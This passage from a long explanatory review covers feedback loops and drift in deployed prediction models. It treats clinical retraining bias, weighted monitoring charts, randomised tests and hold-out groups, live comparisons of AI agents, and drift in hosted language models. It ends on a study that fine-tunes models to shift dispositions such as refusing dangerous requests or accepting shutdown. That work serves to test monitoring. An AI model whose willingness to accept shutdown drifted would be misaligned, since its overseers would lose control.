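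- **Threshold:** Choosing the threshold with the best initial F1 score, a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% scored slightly lower at first but gave better average performance after 2002.
- **Model size:** Without a loop, a large neural network beat a simple regression once it had enough data. With a loop and a 20% false positive rate, it deteriorated much faster, because it was better at learning the false outcomes. At 10% there was no clear difference.
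- **Update schedule:** Frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones if the hospital kept all its old data. They did more harm if it trained only on a recent window.

The corrupted records were hard to find afterwards. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the three methods tested did better than chance. A silent trial, in which a model runs without showing anyone its forecasts, can't reveal the problem before launch either, because the feedback loop starts only when doctors see the forecasts.

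### When prevented deaths enter the training data

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the self-defeating loop of the hospital example using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one test, models predicted death after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period and deployed it in the next. When a correct warning prevented a death in the simulation, they changed the recorded outcome to survival. They call the share of correct warnings that prevent a death the effective intervention rate.

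At a rate of only 5%, a single retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the hospital example. Marking or removing the patients whose care the model had influenced did not restore the lost specificity.

But prevented deaths may not explain the whole fall. To represent neglect, the researchers also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly predicted would survive. If a tenth of the patients died, as in Adam and colleagues' cohort, this would alter about 4 outcomes per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the prevented deaths. Deaths among patients who looked safe may also distort a model more than survivals among patients who looked ill.

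One model's feedback loop can also degrade another model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model for kidney injury and later trained a second model to forecast death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but a measure of how well it found the rare deaths without raising false alarms fell from 0.23 to 0.16. The team monitoring the second model might not suspect the first.

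ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the researchers advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site before using it. They also recommend recording how and when predictions influence care, because most remedies need this information.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, collected such information for CHARTwatch, which has warned of deteriorating patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of them, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The simulation that best matched these observations assumed that alerts saved 10% of the patients they correctly identified.

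For CHARTwatch, the bias from a single retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over repeated retraining. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger fall at half that intervention rate, so the size of the harm seems to depend heavily on the model, the patients and the assumptions. The 10% is also uncertain because it relies on people's judgement of what would have happened without the alert.

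Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but no deterioration may reduce the bias. However, this also removes ordinary false alarms, so the only alerts left in the retraining data are those followed by deterioration. This could make the retrained model overconfident.

### Why observed predictive values mislead

A hospital that never retrains its model still has to monitor it, and the feedback loop distorts the monitoring data. Feng and colleagues compared ways to handle this distortion for their readmission model. The model forecasts each patient's risk of an unplanned return within 30 days under two options, with or without a follow-up appointment after five days. The hospital wants to know how good the forecasts are for each option, but it sees each patient's outcome only under the option the doctor chose, and the forecast influenced that choice.

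The next table gives an invented example for the option of no follow-up. The model flags 1,000 of 2,000 patients as likely to return without follow-up.

| Patients | Risk without follow-up | Doctors give follow-up to | Left without follow-up | Of these, readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 flagged, very high risk | 80% | 450 | 50 | 40 |
| 500 flagged, high risk | 60% | 250 | 250 | 150 |
| 500 unflagged, moderate risk | 30% | 250 | 250 | 75 |
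| 500 unflagged, low risk | 10% | 50 | 450 | 45 |

If nobody received follow-up, 700 of the 1,000 flagged patients would return, so the actual positive predictive value is 70%. Among the 300 flagged patients who received no follow-up, 190 return, or 63%. This observed value is too low because doctors gave follow-up to most of the patients at highest risk, which excluded them from the calculation.

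The true negative predictive value is 80%, because 800 of the 1,000 unflagged patients would stay out of hospital. The observed value is 580 out of 700, or 83%, which is too high because doctors also gave follow-up to many moderate-risk patients, leaving mostly those who were unlikely to return.

The hospital can correct both figures if it knows how likely each patient was to go without follow-up. In the highest-risk group that probability was 10%, so each patient left without follow-up counts as ten, and the 40 readmissions among them count as 400. In the next group the probability was 50%, so 150 readmissions count as 300. Together they make 700 out of 1,000, the true 70%. This method is called inverse propensity weighting, where a patient's propensity is the probability of receiving a given option.

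### Three criteria and two sources of data

Feng and colleagues considered three definitions of acceptable performance. Each depends on what would happen if patients received a given treatment option, so a change in doctors' choices does not by itself count as a decline in performance.

1. **Average predictive values:** The positive and negative predictive values for each option stay above set limits. Hospitals already know these measures, but one group of patients can get worse forecasts while another gets better ones, leaving the average unchanged.
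2. **Subgroup predictive values:** The same limits apply within chosen groups of patients. This can reveal a local decline, but it takes more data to set the limits, and checking many groups increases the chance of a false alarm unless the chart corrects for it.
3. **Over-confidence:** No forecast is more extreme than the true risk by more than a tolerance δ. With a tolerance of two points, a forecast of 80% fails if the true risk is 70%, and a forecast of 20% fails if the true risk is 30%. A forecast of 80% passes if the true risk is 90%, because it isn't extreme enough to count as over-confident.

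They combined each criterion with two sources of data: observed data, in which doctors choose the option after seeing the forecast, and randomised data, in which the option is assigned at random with known probabilities.

### The naive and weighted charts

All the charts are versions of the CUSUM, a control chart that adds up small deviations so that a lasting decline eventually stands out. For patient i, let Aᵢ be the option received, Yᵢ the outcome and ŷᵢ(Xᵢ, a) the outcome that the model predicts under option a from the patient's data Xᵢ. Write 1{…} for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and c_av for the lowest acceptable predictive value for option a and outcome v. The naive chart uses the observed data as they are:

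Ĉ_naive(t) = max over τ, a, v of Σᵢ₌τ…ₜ (c_av − 1{Yᵢ = v}) × 1{ŷᵢ(Xᵢ, a) = v and Aᵢ = a}

The chart uses the largest sum over all possible starting times τ, because the time of a change is unknown. If the limit is 0.7, each correct positive prediction subtracts 0.3 from the sum and each wrong one adds 0.7. At a true predictive value of 70%, these average out to zero. But at the observed 63%, the sum rises by nearly 7 for every 100 flagged patients without follow-up, and the chart moves towards an alarm although the model is as good as before. For the negative predictive value, the error instead lowers the sum by about 3 per 100 patients, which can hide a real decline.

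The weighted chart corrects this with the propensity pᵢ(a), the probability that patient i would receive option a:

Ĉ_weighted(t) = max over τ, a, v of Σᵢ₌τ…ₜ (c_av − 1{Yᵢ = v and Aᵢ = a}/pᵢ(a)) × 1{ŷᵢ(Xᵢ, a) = v}

The chart includes every patient for whom the model predicted outcome v under option a, whichever option they received. A readmitted patient who went without follow-up, when the chance of that was only 10%, adds 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, while the nine similar patients who got follow-up add 0.7 each. The average is right, but a few patients have a large influence, which makes the chart noisy. For a patient with an 80% risk, the variance of the weighted term is about 7.4 at a propensity of 10% and about 1.0 at 50%.

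With observed data, the correction requires two assumptions, positivity and conditional exchangeability. Positivity means that every patient has some chance of receiving each option. If doctors always arrange follow-up when the forecast is above 90%, the data contain no outcomes without follow-up for those patients, and weighting can't supply them. Feng and colleagues note that a more accurate model makes this problem more likely, presumably because doctors follow it more closely. Conditional exchangeability means that among patients with the same recorded facts and forecasts, the choice of option is unrelated to how they would fare under it. This fails if a doctor arranges follow-up because a patient lives alone, but nobody records that fact. The hospital can't verify this second assumption from its data. Randomising which option patients receive satisfies both assumptions by design.

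The hospital must also estimate the propensities before it can use the weighted chart on observed data. This takes a preliminary period in which doctors use the model while researchers learn how they respond to it. If doctors' trust in the model later changes, the estimates become outdated, so the hospital needs a second chart to detect that change.

The over-confidence chart doesn't use the weights. It compares each patient's outcome with the forecast for the option the patient received. For a forecast f̂ above 50%, it adds f̂ − Y − δ, where Y is 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise. For lower forecasts, it adds Y − f̂ − δ. If no forecast is over-confident, the average can't exceed zero for any mix of patients, so the chart doesn't need positivity to control false alarms. With observed data, it still needs conditional exchangeability.

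### The simulation and its results

Feng and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 simulated patients and then left it unchanged. In the observed data, doctors followed the model closely. When it predicted that a patient's risk would be 50 points lower with one option, they chose that option 95% of the time. In the randomised data, the recommended option was also favoured, but such patients received it only 73% of the time. A patient who received the other option therefore had a weight of 21 in the observed data and 3.7 in the randomised data.

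At time 500 the researchers changed the patients' true risks. They created twelve settings by varying whether the change affected outcomes with or without follow-up, whether it moved risks by 10 or 20 points, and which patients it affected. It affected either all patients, a group that the charts already tracked (40% of patients), or a group that only partly matched the tracked ones (35%). The change exceeded the two-point tolerance in every setting, so a good chart should have raised an alarm in all twelve. The researchers set the limits to allow a 10% chance of any false alarm over 4,000 time points, whereas a three-sigma chart would give about eleven false alarms over 4,000 independent points.

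The naive chart was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but it had a head start because the observed positive predictive value had already fallen when doctors began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. A hospital that tested it only on a change affecting all patients would have chosen it because of that head start.

Among the charts that adjusted for the doctors' choices, those for over-confidence were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Their advantage tended to be larger when the change was smaller or affected fewer patients, and one likely reason for it is that they don't use large weights, which add noise. They had this advantage even though the researchers had set the limits for the other two criteria in a way that made those charts more sensitive than usual. Whether subgroup charts did better than average ones depended on how widespread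 the change was and whether it fell within a tracked group.

Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with follow-up and slowed it when the change affected outcomes without follow-up. Most patients in the observed data had no follow-up, so there was already plenty of information about outcomes without it, and randomisation moved some of those patients to follow-up. Randomisation helped the charts for predictive values more, because it reduced their extreme weights, while the over-confidence charts performed about equally well on observed and randomised data.

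Feng and colleagues conclude that an over-confidence chart on observed data is a reasonable choice for this model. The hospital may have to recalibrate the model first, because the chart can also raise an alarm about a small group whose forecasts were wrong from the start.

### What a simulation cannot establish

The type of change simulated may have favoured the over-confidence charts. It lowered risks above 50% and raised those below, which made existing forecasts too extreme, the error these charts are designed to detect. If high risks had risen and low risks had fallen, the forecasts would not have been extreme enough, and the charts are not designed to react to that.

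The simulation also made the adjustments easier than they would be in practice. The researchers assumed that errors in the estimated propensities were negligible, and the simulated doctors had no private information about their patients and never changed how they responded to the model. A few plausible simulated failures are enough to show that a naive chart is unreliable, but a simulation can't show that a hospital's doctors satisfy conditional exchangeability, or how many of them follow the forecasts.

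Real feedback loops can take other forms, some of which Feng and colleagues list. Doctors may consult the model only for difficult cases, which changes which patients appear in the record. Insurers may pay for follow-up according to the forecast. Emergency staff may be more likely to readmit patients the model once flagged, in which case the forecast affects the outcome directly, even if follow-up was assigned at random.

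The adjusted charts remove one explanation for a changed score, because a shift in who gets follow-up no longer looks like a decline in the model. But an alarm still doesn't show what caused it. The researchers knew the cause only because they had programmed it.

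## Randomised tests: changing some outputs on purpose to find the loop's effect

Operators can learn what a feedback loop does by assigning some of the system's outputs at random. Suppose a bank's model predicts which small firms will become insolvent within a year. Half the firms are strong, with a 5% risk, and half are weak, with a 25% risk. The model labels the weak ones "likely to fail", and a year later 25% of the labelled firms have failed, compared with 5% of the others. This gap would appear even if the labels had no effect, because the labelled firms were already more likely to fail.

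If the bank assigns the labels by coin toss instead, each group contains about as many strong firms as weak ones, and about 15% of each should fail if the label has no effect. If 20% of the labelled firms fail, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the label added about five points, perhaps because the bank refused those firms credit. Random assignment also balances circumstances that nobody recorded, which weighting can't do. Both groups are observed in the same year, so a recession affects them equally.

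The labels could also change which firms apply to the bank next year. This is a separate effect and needs a separate test.

### CheckerBoard: testing whether predictions change later inputs

The CheckerBoard method of Gower-Winter and colleagues replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern that reverses at regular intervals, and checks for changes in later inputs. For example, a lender might approve all small-loan applications and reject all large-loan ones, then reverse the rule after 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, small-loan applications become more common before the reversal and large-loan applications after it. A general trend towards small loans would continue after the reversal.

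Each period between reversals is a trial. The method compares the first 100 cases of a trial with the last 100 to calculate the change in density, or how common cases are in each region. It does this separately for cases the forced prediction got right and cases it got wrong. After the last trial, a statistical test checks whether the two sets of changes differ.

The researchers tested the method on simulated data drawn from 200 clusters of cases, 100 for each class. Each cluster had a weight, initially between 0 and 1, that set how often it produced a case. When a prediction triggered the loop, the cluster's weight rose by a small amount, the loop's strength. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run and a significance level of 1%.

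Longer trials gave the loop more time to develop, and the detection rate rose at every strength. But even with trials of 2,500 cases, detection declined for strengths below 0.001. Longer trials also allow more time for outside changes. When the researchers moved all the clusters to random positions at intervals, detection got only somewhat worse until the moves came more often than once per trial, and then it dropped sharply. Slow movement of the clusters did little harm on average, but the method can still fail if a group of cases drifts from one region to another within a trial, because this looks like an effect of the predictions.

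The reversals follow a regular schedule, so an outside cycle with the same rhythm might also distort the test's results. A lender that reversed its rule every Monday could mistake the effect of a fortnightly pay cycle for the loop's effect. Choosing the rule for each trial at random would make it unlikely that the changes matched an outside cycle.

The method gave false alarms more often than its significance level suggests. It reported a loop in 0% to 20% of runs that had none, depending on the setting. Because it tests two classes, a 1% level should give a false alarm in at most about 2% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider the observed rates low, but an operator who relied on the nominal level would trust the alarms too much. The false alarm rate also matters when interpreting low detection rates. In a test with self-defeating loops, the method detected 4% of the weakest loops,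 which is below its 10% false alarm rate in runs without a loop.

The method also needs control of most cases. When the researchers forced every prediction, it detected the loop in every run. The detection rate fell to 58% when a simple classifier with a fixed threshold handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when the classifier handled half. Dividing the inputs into four regions instead of two raised these rates to 100% and 12%.

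The detection rate falls because the classifier always gives similar cases the same prediction. With a classifier that predicted at random, the method could give up as many as 75% of the cases before detection fell much. With a consistent classifier, the loop soon pushes the data as far as it can, after which the distribution stops changing and the method has nothing to detect. This is a serious limitation for monitoring, because a system that has run for years may already have reached this state. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with forced predictions for everyone and gradually handing cases to the model, but an operator can do this only at launch.

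ADWIN, a standard drift detector that monitored the inputs, found all but the weakest loops when paired with the threshold classifier, and did better than CheckerBoard. However, its alarm doesn't show which kind of drift occurred. DDM, another standard detector, monitors the error rate and found none of the loops, because a self-fulfilling loop can make predictions more accurate.

The researchers found no real dataset with a known loop, so they added artificial loops to three real datasets. CheckerBoard detected nearly all the loops in data on loans and drinking water, except at the lowest strength. It failed on credit-card transactions, of which only 0.172% were fraudulent.

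### Randomising predictions before deployment

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test whether a prediction changes the outcome of the case it concerns. Their method runs while an organisation is still collecting training data. It gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, waits for the outcome, and compares the outcome rates of the two groups with a chi-squared test. For a binary outcome, the number of cases needed in each group is

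N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after predictions of 0 and 1, and χ² is the test's critical value, which is 3.841 at the 5% level. For rates of 10% and 15%, the sum is 0.25 and the difference is 0.05, so the fraction is 0.4375/0.005 = 87.5 and N is about 336. For rates of 10% and 11%, the difference is one fifth as large and N is about 7,200, which is about 21 times as many cases.

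These numbers are too small for a reliable test. To derive the formula, Gower-Winter and Krempl fill a table with the outcomes expected on average, calculate the chi-squared statistic from it, and set this equal to the critical value. But the statistic from a real experiment varies by chance and falls below the critical value about half the time, so the test's power, its probability of detecting a real effect, is only about one half.

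The usual target is 80% power. To reach it, an operator can replace 3.841, which is 1.96², with (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. This roughly doubles the number of cases.

| Outcome rates | Cases per group from the formula (about 50% power) | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 40 | 82 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 687 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,219 | 14,752 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 3,793 | 7,751 |

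Changes in the rate of a rare outcome are difficult to detect. In the last row, the rate rises by half, the same relative increase as from 10% to 15%, but the test needs about 11 times as many cases.

An operator can also use the formula to find which effects are too small to detect with a given number of cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of rates that the test can't tell apart. Suppose a hospital can randomise 1,000 patients per group and the outcome rate after a prediction of 0 is 10%. The region then covers rates between about 7.5% and 12.8% after a prediction of 1. A negative result would mean that the effect is probably not large, but the hospital couldn't conclude that there is no loop. In the paper's simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were not enough when the two rates were nearly equal.

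The test compares only overall rates, so it can miss effects that cancel out. If a warning helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, the two groups being compared have the same outcome rate. Outcomes that take years to appear delay the result. People may also respond differently to random predictions than to good ones. Doctors who notice that the warnings make no sense will soon ignore them, and the test would then understate the effect of a model they trust.

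The new method detected a feedback loop more consistently than the earlier test by Adam and colleagues, and with a tenth of the data. The earlier test looks for a change in the share of positive cases that a deployed model flags. In the loop used for the comparison, only wrong predictions change outcomes. An accurate model makes few errors, so the earlier test had little to detect, while the new method's random predictions are wrong about half the time. However, Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild the earlier test from its published description, so their version may differ from the original.

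They also applied their method to the Open Bandit data from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had randomised where recommended items appeared. They treated the left or right position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). Even in the men's data, where the effect was tiny and clicks were rare, only 52.3% of repeated samples of 100,000 gave a significant result.

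This is a randomised experiment, but a position on a page isn't a prediction, and it is unsurprising that layout can affect clicks. The two results also don't establish that men and women respond differently, which would require testing the difference directly. The case study is more useful as a warning about sample size.

### Adding a little noise to live predictions

An operator who can't replace predictions altogether can alter them slightly. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) add a small amount of random noise to each published prediction and check whether the system's next prediction for the same item changes with the noise. Because the noise is random, any effect it has on the next prediction must come through a loop. The operator doesn't need to know how the loop works, which helps when many models feed into each other.

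If a fraction β of any change in one prediction carries over to the next, regressing the next prediction on the noise estimates β with a standard error of

sd(next prediction) / (sd(noise) × √n)

where n is the number of predictions. Suppose the next prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5. With noise of 0.1, a standard error of 0.01 takes 250,000 predictions, and with noise of 0.25 it takes 40,000. Using the current prediction to explain part of the variation in the next one reduces these numbers. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the trade-off: more noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes the published predictions worse.

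Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier from a working search engine, because engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems. They used about 50,000 historical records and added artificial feedback, using half a dozen rules that broke the method's assumptions. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, and noise of that size would move a prediction of 50% to about 52.5%. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. This shows that small noise can be enough to estimate feedback, although the pilot did not measure a real loop.

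The method can't detect feedback that shifts every later prediction by the same amount, because it uses only differences between predictions. To measure the total effect of having a model, an operator needs a comparison group without one.

### Hold-out groups

The event rate among a hospital's high-risk patients fell from 40% to 20% after it introduced a model, and a random hold-out group would let the hospital estimate how much of that fall the model caused. If 30% of similar patients in the hold-out group have the event in the second year, the model accounts for half the fall. With 200 patients in the group, the margin of error on the 30% is about six points either way, so the model's share could be from about 20% to 80%. With 1,000 patients, it would be between about 36% and 64%.

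A group for retraining the model usually has to be larger. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, choose the size n that minimises the total cost

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where N is the total number of people, k₁ is the average cost for someone without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for someone whose score comes from a model trained on n people. A larger hold-out group leaves more people without a score but improves the next model.

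Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, N is 400,000. The best size was 10,271 women, or about 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method suggested 13,313, but the expected number of cases over five years hardly changed, from 8,172 to 8,164. The exact size therefore matters little near the optimum, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a group that is slightly too large rather than too small. (They used synthetic data to estimate how the model improves with more training. They also multiply the risk of treated women by 0.37, although the trial they cite found that aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its untreated level. This makes the case counts too low, but should matter less for the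 best size.)

The best hold-out share shrinks as the population grows. If the model's squared error is proportional to 1/n, the best hold-out size grows with the square root of N, so a population four times as large needs a hold-out group only twice as large.

Women in the hold-out group go without the score during one period, but the improved model helps mostly different women in the next. Hospitals can't replace the hold-out group with patients who received a score but no treatment, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

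Hold-out groups can also become contaminated. Doctors who use a score every day learn which patients it flags, and may start treating similar patients in the hold-out group. Suppose the event rate is 30% without the model and 20% with it. If doctors apply what they have learned to half of the hold-out patients, the rate falls to 25% and the model seems half as effective as it is. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this when the data are used for retraining, because they regard a lasting change in doctors' behaviour as part of the drift that the next model should learn. Contamination is more serious for monitoring, because the hospital would mistake an effect of the model for intrinsic drift.

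One remedy is to randomise clinicians or whole hospitals instead of individual patients. But patients in the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 patients from two hospitals provide less information than 1,000 chosen individually. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, add that this creates a postcode lottery, in which the quality of care depends on where people live.

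### Ethical objections and possible answers

A hospital or bank that randomises predictions gives some people wrong ones on purpose. A patient in danger might get a reassuring forecast, or a sound firm might lose a loan and fail. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that CheckerBoard requires deliberate misclassification and is unsuitable where that would be unethical. Hold-out groups don't involve false predictions, but doctors still go without information that could help their patients. Fybish and Susnjak note that hold-out groups are difficult to use for models that forecast readmission or death.

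Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to use a hold-out group can be the less ethical choice. Without one, they argue, a model that changes care can't be updated accurately, and everyone gets worse scores. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm from inaccurate scores grows in proportion to the population if a hospital never updates its model or retrains it naively. With a hold-out group of the right size and frequent enough updates, the harm grows only as N^(2/3), so a population eight times as large has four times the harm. This argument is strongest when going without a score does little harm, as with tooth decay. It fails if leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable.

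Asking for volunteers seems fairer, but a model trained on volunteers may work poorly for other patients, who differ from them. Chislett and colleagues also argue that consent doesn't justify exposing people to serious harm. In Britain, doctors don't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, but they may ethically need it to withhold a score for the benefit of other patients.

Operators can reduce the harm by randomising only a small share of cases. The pre-eclampsia example needed 2.6% of the women, and a test for a large effect on outcomes may need only a few hundred people. Fewer people are then affected, but the experiment is no safer for each of them. Randomising a small share doesn't work for CheckerBoard, which needs to control most of the cases.

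Operators can also randomise only borderline decisions. A bank that refuses loans above a 10% default risk could decide at random for applicants between 9.5% and 10.5%. This costs the bank little because it is almost indifferent about these applicants, and none of them has a clear claim to a different answer. Adding small noise to predictions has a similar effect, because it changes only decisions that were already close to the threshold. But the results apply only to borderline cases, so the bank would learn little about how a refusal affects its safest applicants.

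Randomised encouragement leaves the final decision to a person. The hospital randomises whether doctors see the score, and doctors can still choose any treatment. The hold-out groups that Chislett and colleagues describe are close to this design, since patients without scores can get the same treatments as everyone else.

The drawback of randomising whether doctors see the score is that the test has less statistical power than one that randomises the treatment itself. Suppose treatment halves a 40% risk of an event, and doctors treat 60% of patients when they see the score and 40% when they don't. The event rates are then 28% and 32%. Dividing the four-point difference in events by the 20-point difference in treatment gives the correct effect, a 20-point reduction, provided showing the score affects patients only through this treatment. But the hospital needs about 2,060 patients per group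 for 80% power, compared with 82 if it randomised the treatment.

All these replies treat the model as beneficial. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether its model helps also doesn't know whether patients in the hold-out group are worse off, which is a good reason to run the experiment at launch.

### Comparing versions of an agent on live traffic

Software firms can often experiment more freely, because reviewers can reject poor code before anyone uses it. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog now offers Online Experiments, which compare versions of an AI agent on production traffic. Teams therefore don't have to rely only on fixed sets of test tasks, which may no longer resemble what customers ask for.

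The most useful comparison for monitoring is with a frozen reference, an earlier version of the whole deployed system that the firm keeps running unchanged. Suppose a firm assigns coding tasks at random to the current version and the frozen one, and both pass review 80% of the time. If the current version later falls to 70% while the frozen one stays at 80%, the cause is something that changed only in the current version. If both fall to 70%, the tasks have probably become harder or the reviewer stricter. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) similarly distinguishes a change in the prompts, which can affect even a frozen model, from a change in performance caused by an update.

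When both versions work in the same altered environment, the firm can't separate intrinsic from performative drift just by comparing them. It also needs some repositories that the agent has never changed.

The results also depend on what the firm randomises. If it assigns individual tasks, both versions work in the same repositories and build on each other's code. If one version writes messy code, both scores fall, and comparing them doesn't reveal the damage. Assigning whole repositories limits each version's effects to its own repositories, but tasks in one repository resemble each other, so the firm needs more tasks. Even with independent tasks, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with 80% power takes about 1,100 tasks per version, and a fall to 79% takes about 25,600.

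After several months, a comparison between repositories reflects both how good each version is and what state it has left its repositories in. The firm can separate these two effects by copying repositories from both groups and giving both versions the same tasks in each copy. If both versions do worse in the repositories the current version has maintained, the accumulated code is probably the cause. If the current version does worse than the other version in both sets of repositories, the problem is in the version itself.

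Another option is a shadow audit, in which several models answer the same request but the user sees only one answer. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* proposes testing audit rates from 1% to 30% of traffic and reporting how much extra computation each rate needs. Shadow audits compare models on identical requests, so they need fewer cases than a random split. But the unused answers never reach the environment, so these audits can't show how a version would change its own later inputs.

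## Laboratory measurements of drift in language models and groups of agents

A shadow audit compares models on the requests customers send, which change over time. An operator who wants to know whether a model has changed since March needs to send it the same prompts each time and score the answers in the same way, as a fixed test battery does. The test is an open loop because the system's earlier outputs don't affect the prompts it gets later. Neither intrinsic nor performative drift can change the score, so any change must come from the system, the measurement or chance.

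An operator can't learn from a fixed battery of tests how the system behaves on inputs it has shaped. Suppose a coding agent solves 80 of 100 fixed tasks in January and 80 again in June. The agent probably hasn't changed, but by June its customers' repositories may be full of near-duplicate functions it wrote, and its work there may pass review far less often.

### How much an unchanged model varies

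Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the operator first needs a noise floor, which is how much results vary when nothing has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to two small models, gpt-4o-mini on OpenAI's servers and llama3.1-8b on a local machine. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses words, and users expect the same answer every time when it is zero.

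The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. The figure in brackets is the average word overlap between two answers, where 1 means they used the same words.

| Model and temperature | Exact repeats | Reworded prompts | Previous answer fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 0 | 0.24 (0.89) | 0.57 (0.63) | 0.20 (0.97) |
| llama3.1-8b, 0 | 0.09 (0.97) | 0.27 (0.79) | 0.10 (0.91) |
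| gpt-4o-mini, 0.7 | 0.99 (0.52) | 1.00 (0.44) | 1.00 (0.71) |
| llama3.1-8b, 0.7 | 0.99 (0.47) | 1.00 (0.40) | 0.97 (0.63) |

Even at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini gave about five to seven different answers to the same prompt. A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.03 to 0.05 on this measure, not zero, because its one distinct answer still counts. The repeated runs used the same prompt and model name, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its servers stayed the same between runs.

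Rewording the prompts alone more than doubled the number of distinct answers at temperature zero. An operator who compares this month's customer conversations with last month's could therefore mistake a change in customers' phrasing for a change in the model.

Feeding a model's previous answer back to it creates a small closed loop. Nicholson describes this as reducing variability, which is true of gpt-4o-mini. But for llama3.1-8b at temperature zero, the number of distinct answers hardly changed and the word overlap between answers fell. Answers can also become more alike without improving.

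Counting words is also a crude way to measure drift, because a harmless paraphrase looks like a large change and adding "not" to medical advice looks like a tiny one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* measured something closer to a score.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared three models' answers to identical questions about moral dilemmas, asked days or weeks apart. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6% of the time. Luna's average stance across the dilemmas still moved by only 0.001, presumably because its answers flipped in both directions.

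An average can stay steady while results on single questions change. On one control question with identical wording, Luna's result moved by 0.17 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1. Repeating prompts can't show whether that movement came from chance or from a change on the provider's side.

### The same name, but a different model or test

An operator who rents a model identifies it by name, but the provider may replace the model and keep the name. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" has referred to successive versions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name, from version drift, in which the provider delivers the same model in a different way. Both are system changes in the sense used here, and *Silent Updates* points out that outsiders can't directly tell whether the model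 has changed or only the way it is run.

The test can also change, and Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, measured how much this matters. The study used a variant of chess in which players can secretly change which of their pieces the opponent must capture to win. At each turn, the model gives probabilities for where the opponent's secret piece is. Its score is its squared error minus the squared error from giving every piece the same probability, so a positive score is worse than a uniform guess.

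Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored +0.053 on new games with the test set-up from an earlier study. Joshi then ran the old set-up and a rebuilt one on the same day, under the same model name. The model scored 0.043 lower with the rebuilt set-up (95% interval 0.018 to 0.067). The next model, Gemini 3.7, scored about 0.037 lower than Gemini 3.1 with the rebuilt set-up. Rebuilding the set-up therefore changed the score about as much as replacing the model, although the sizes aren't strictly comparable because each model chooses how many pieces to name.

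Six parts of the set-up changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. But running both tests on the same day separates the effect of changing the measurement from the effects of most changes in the model. An operator who has to revise a test battery can do the same by running the old and new versions side by side for a while.

### Drift at known doses

The researchers in these studies didn't create a harmful change, so their results don't show whether a battery would detect one. Kaplan (2026) did create such a change, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by fine-tuning two small open models to alter a disposition, a stable tendency such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which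 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no such reasoning phase.

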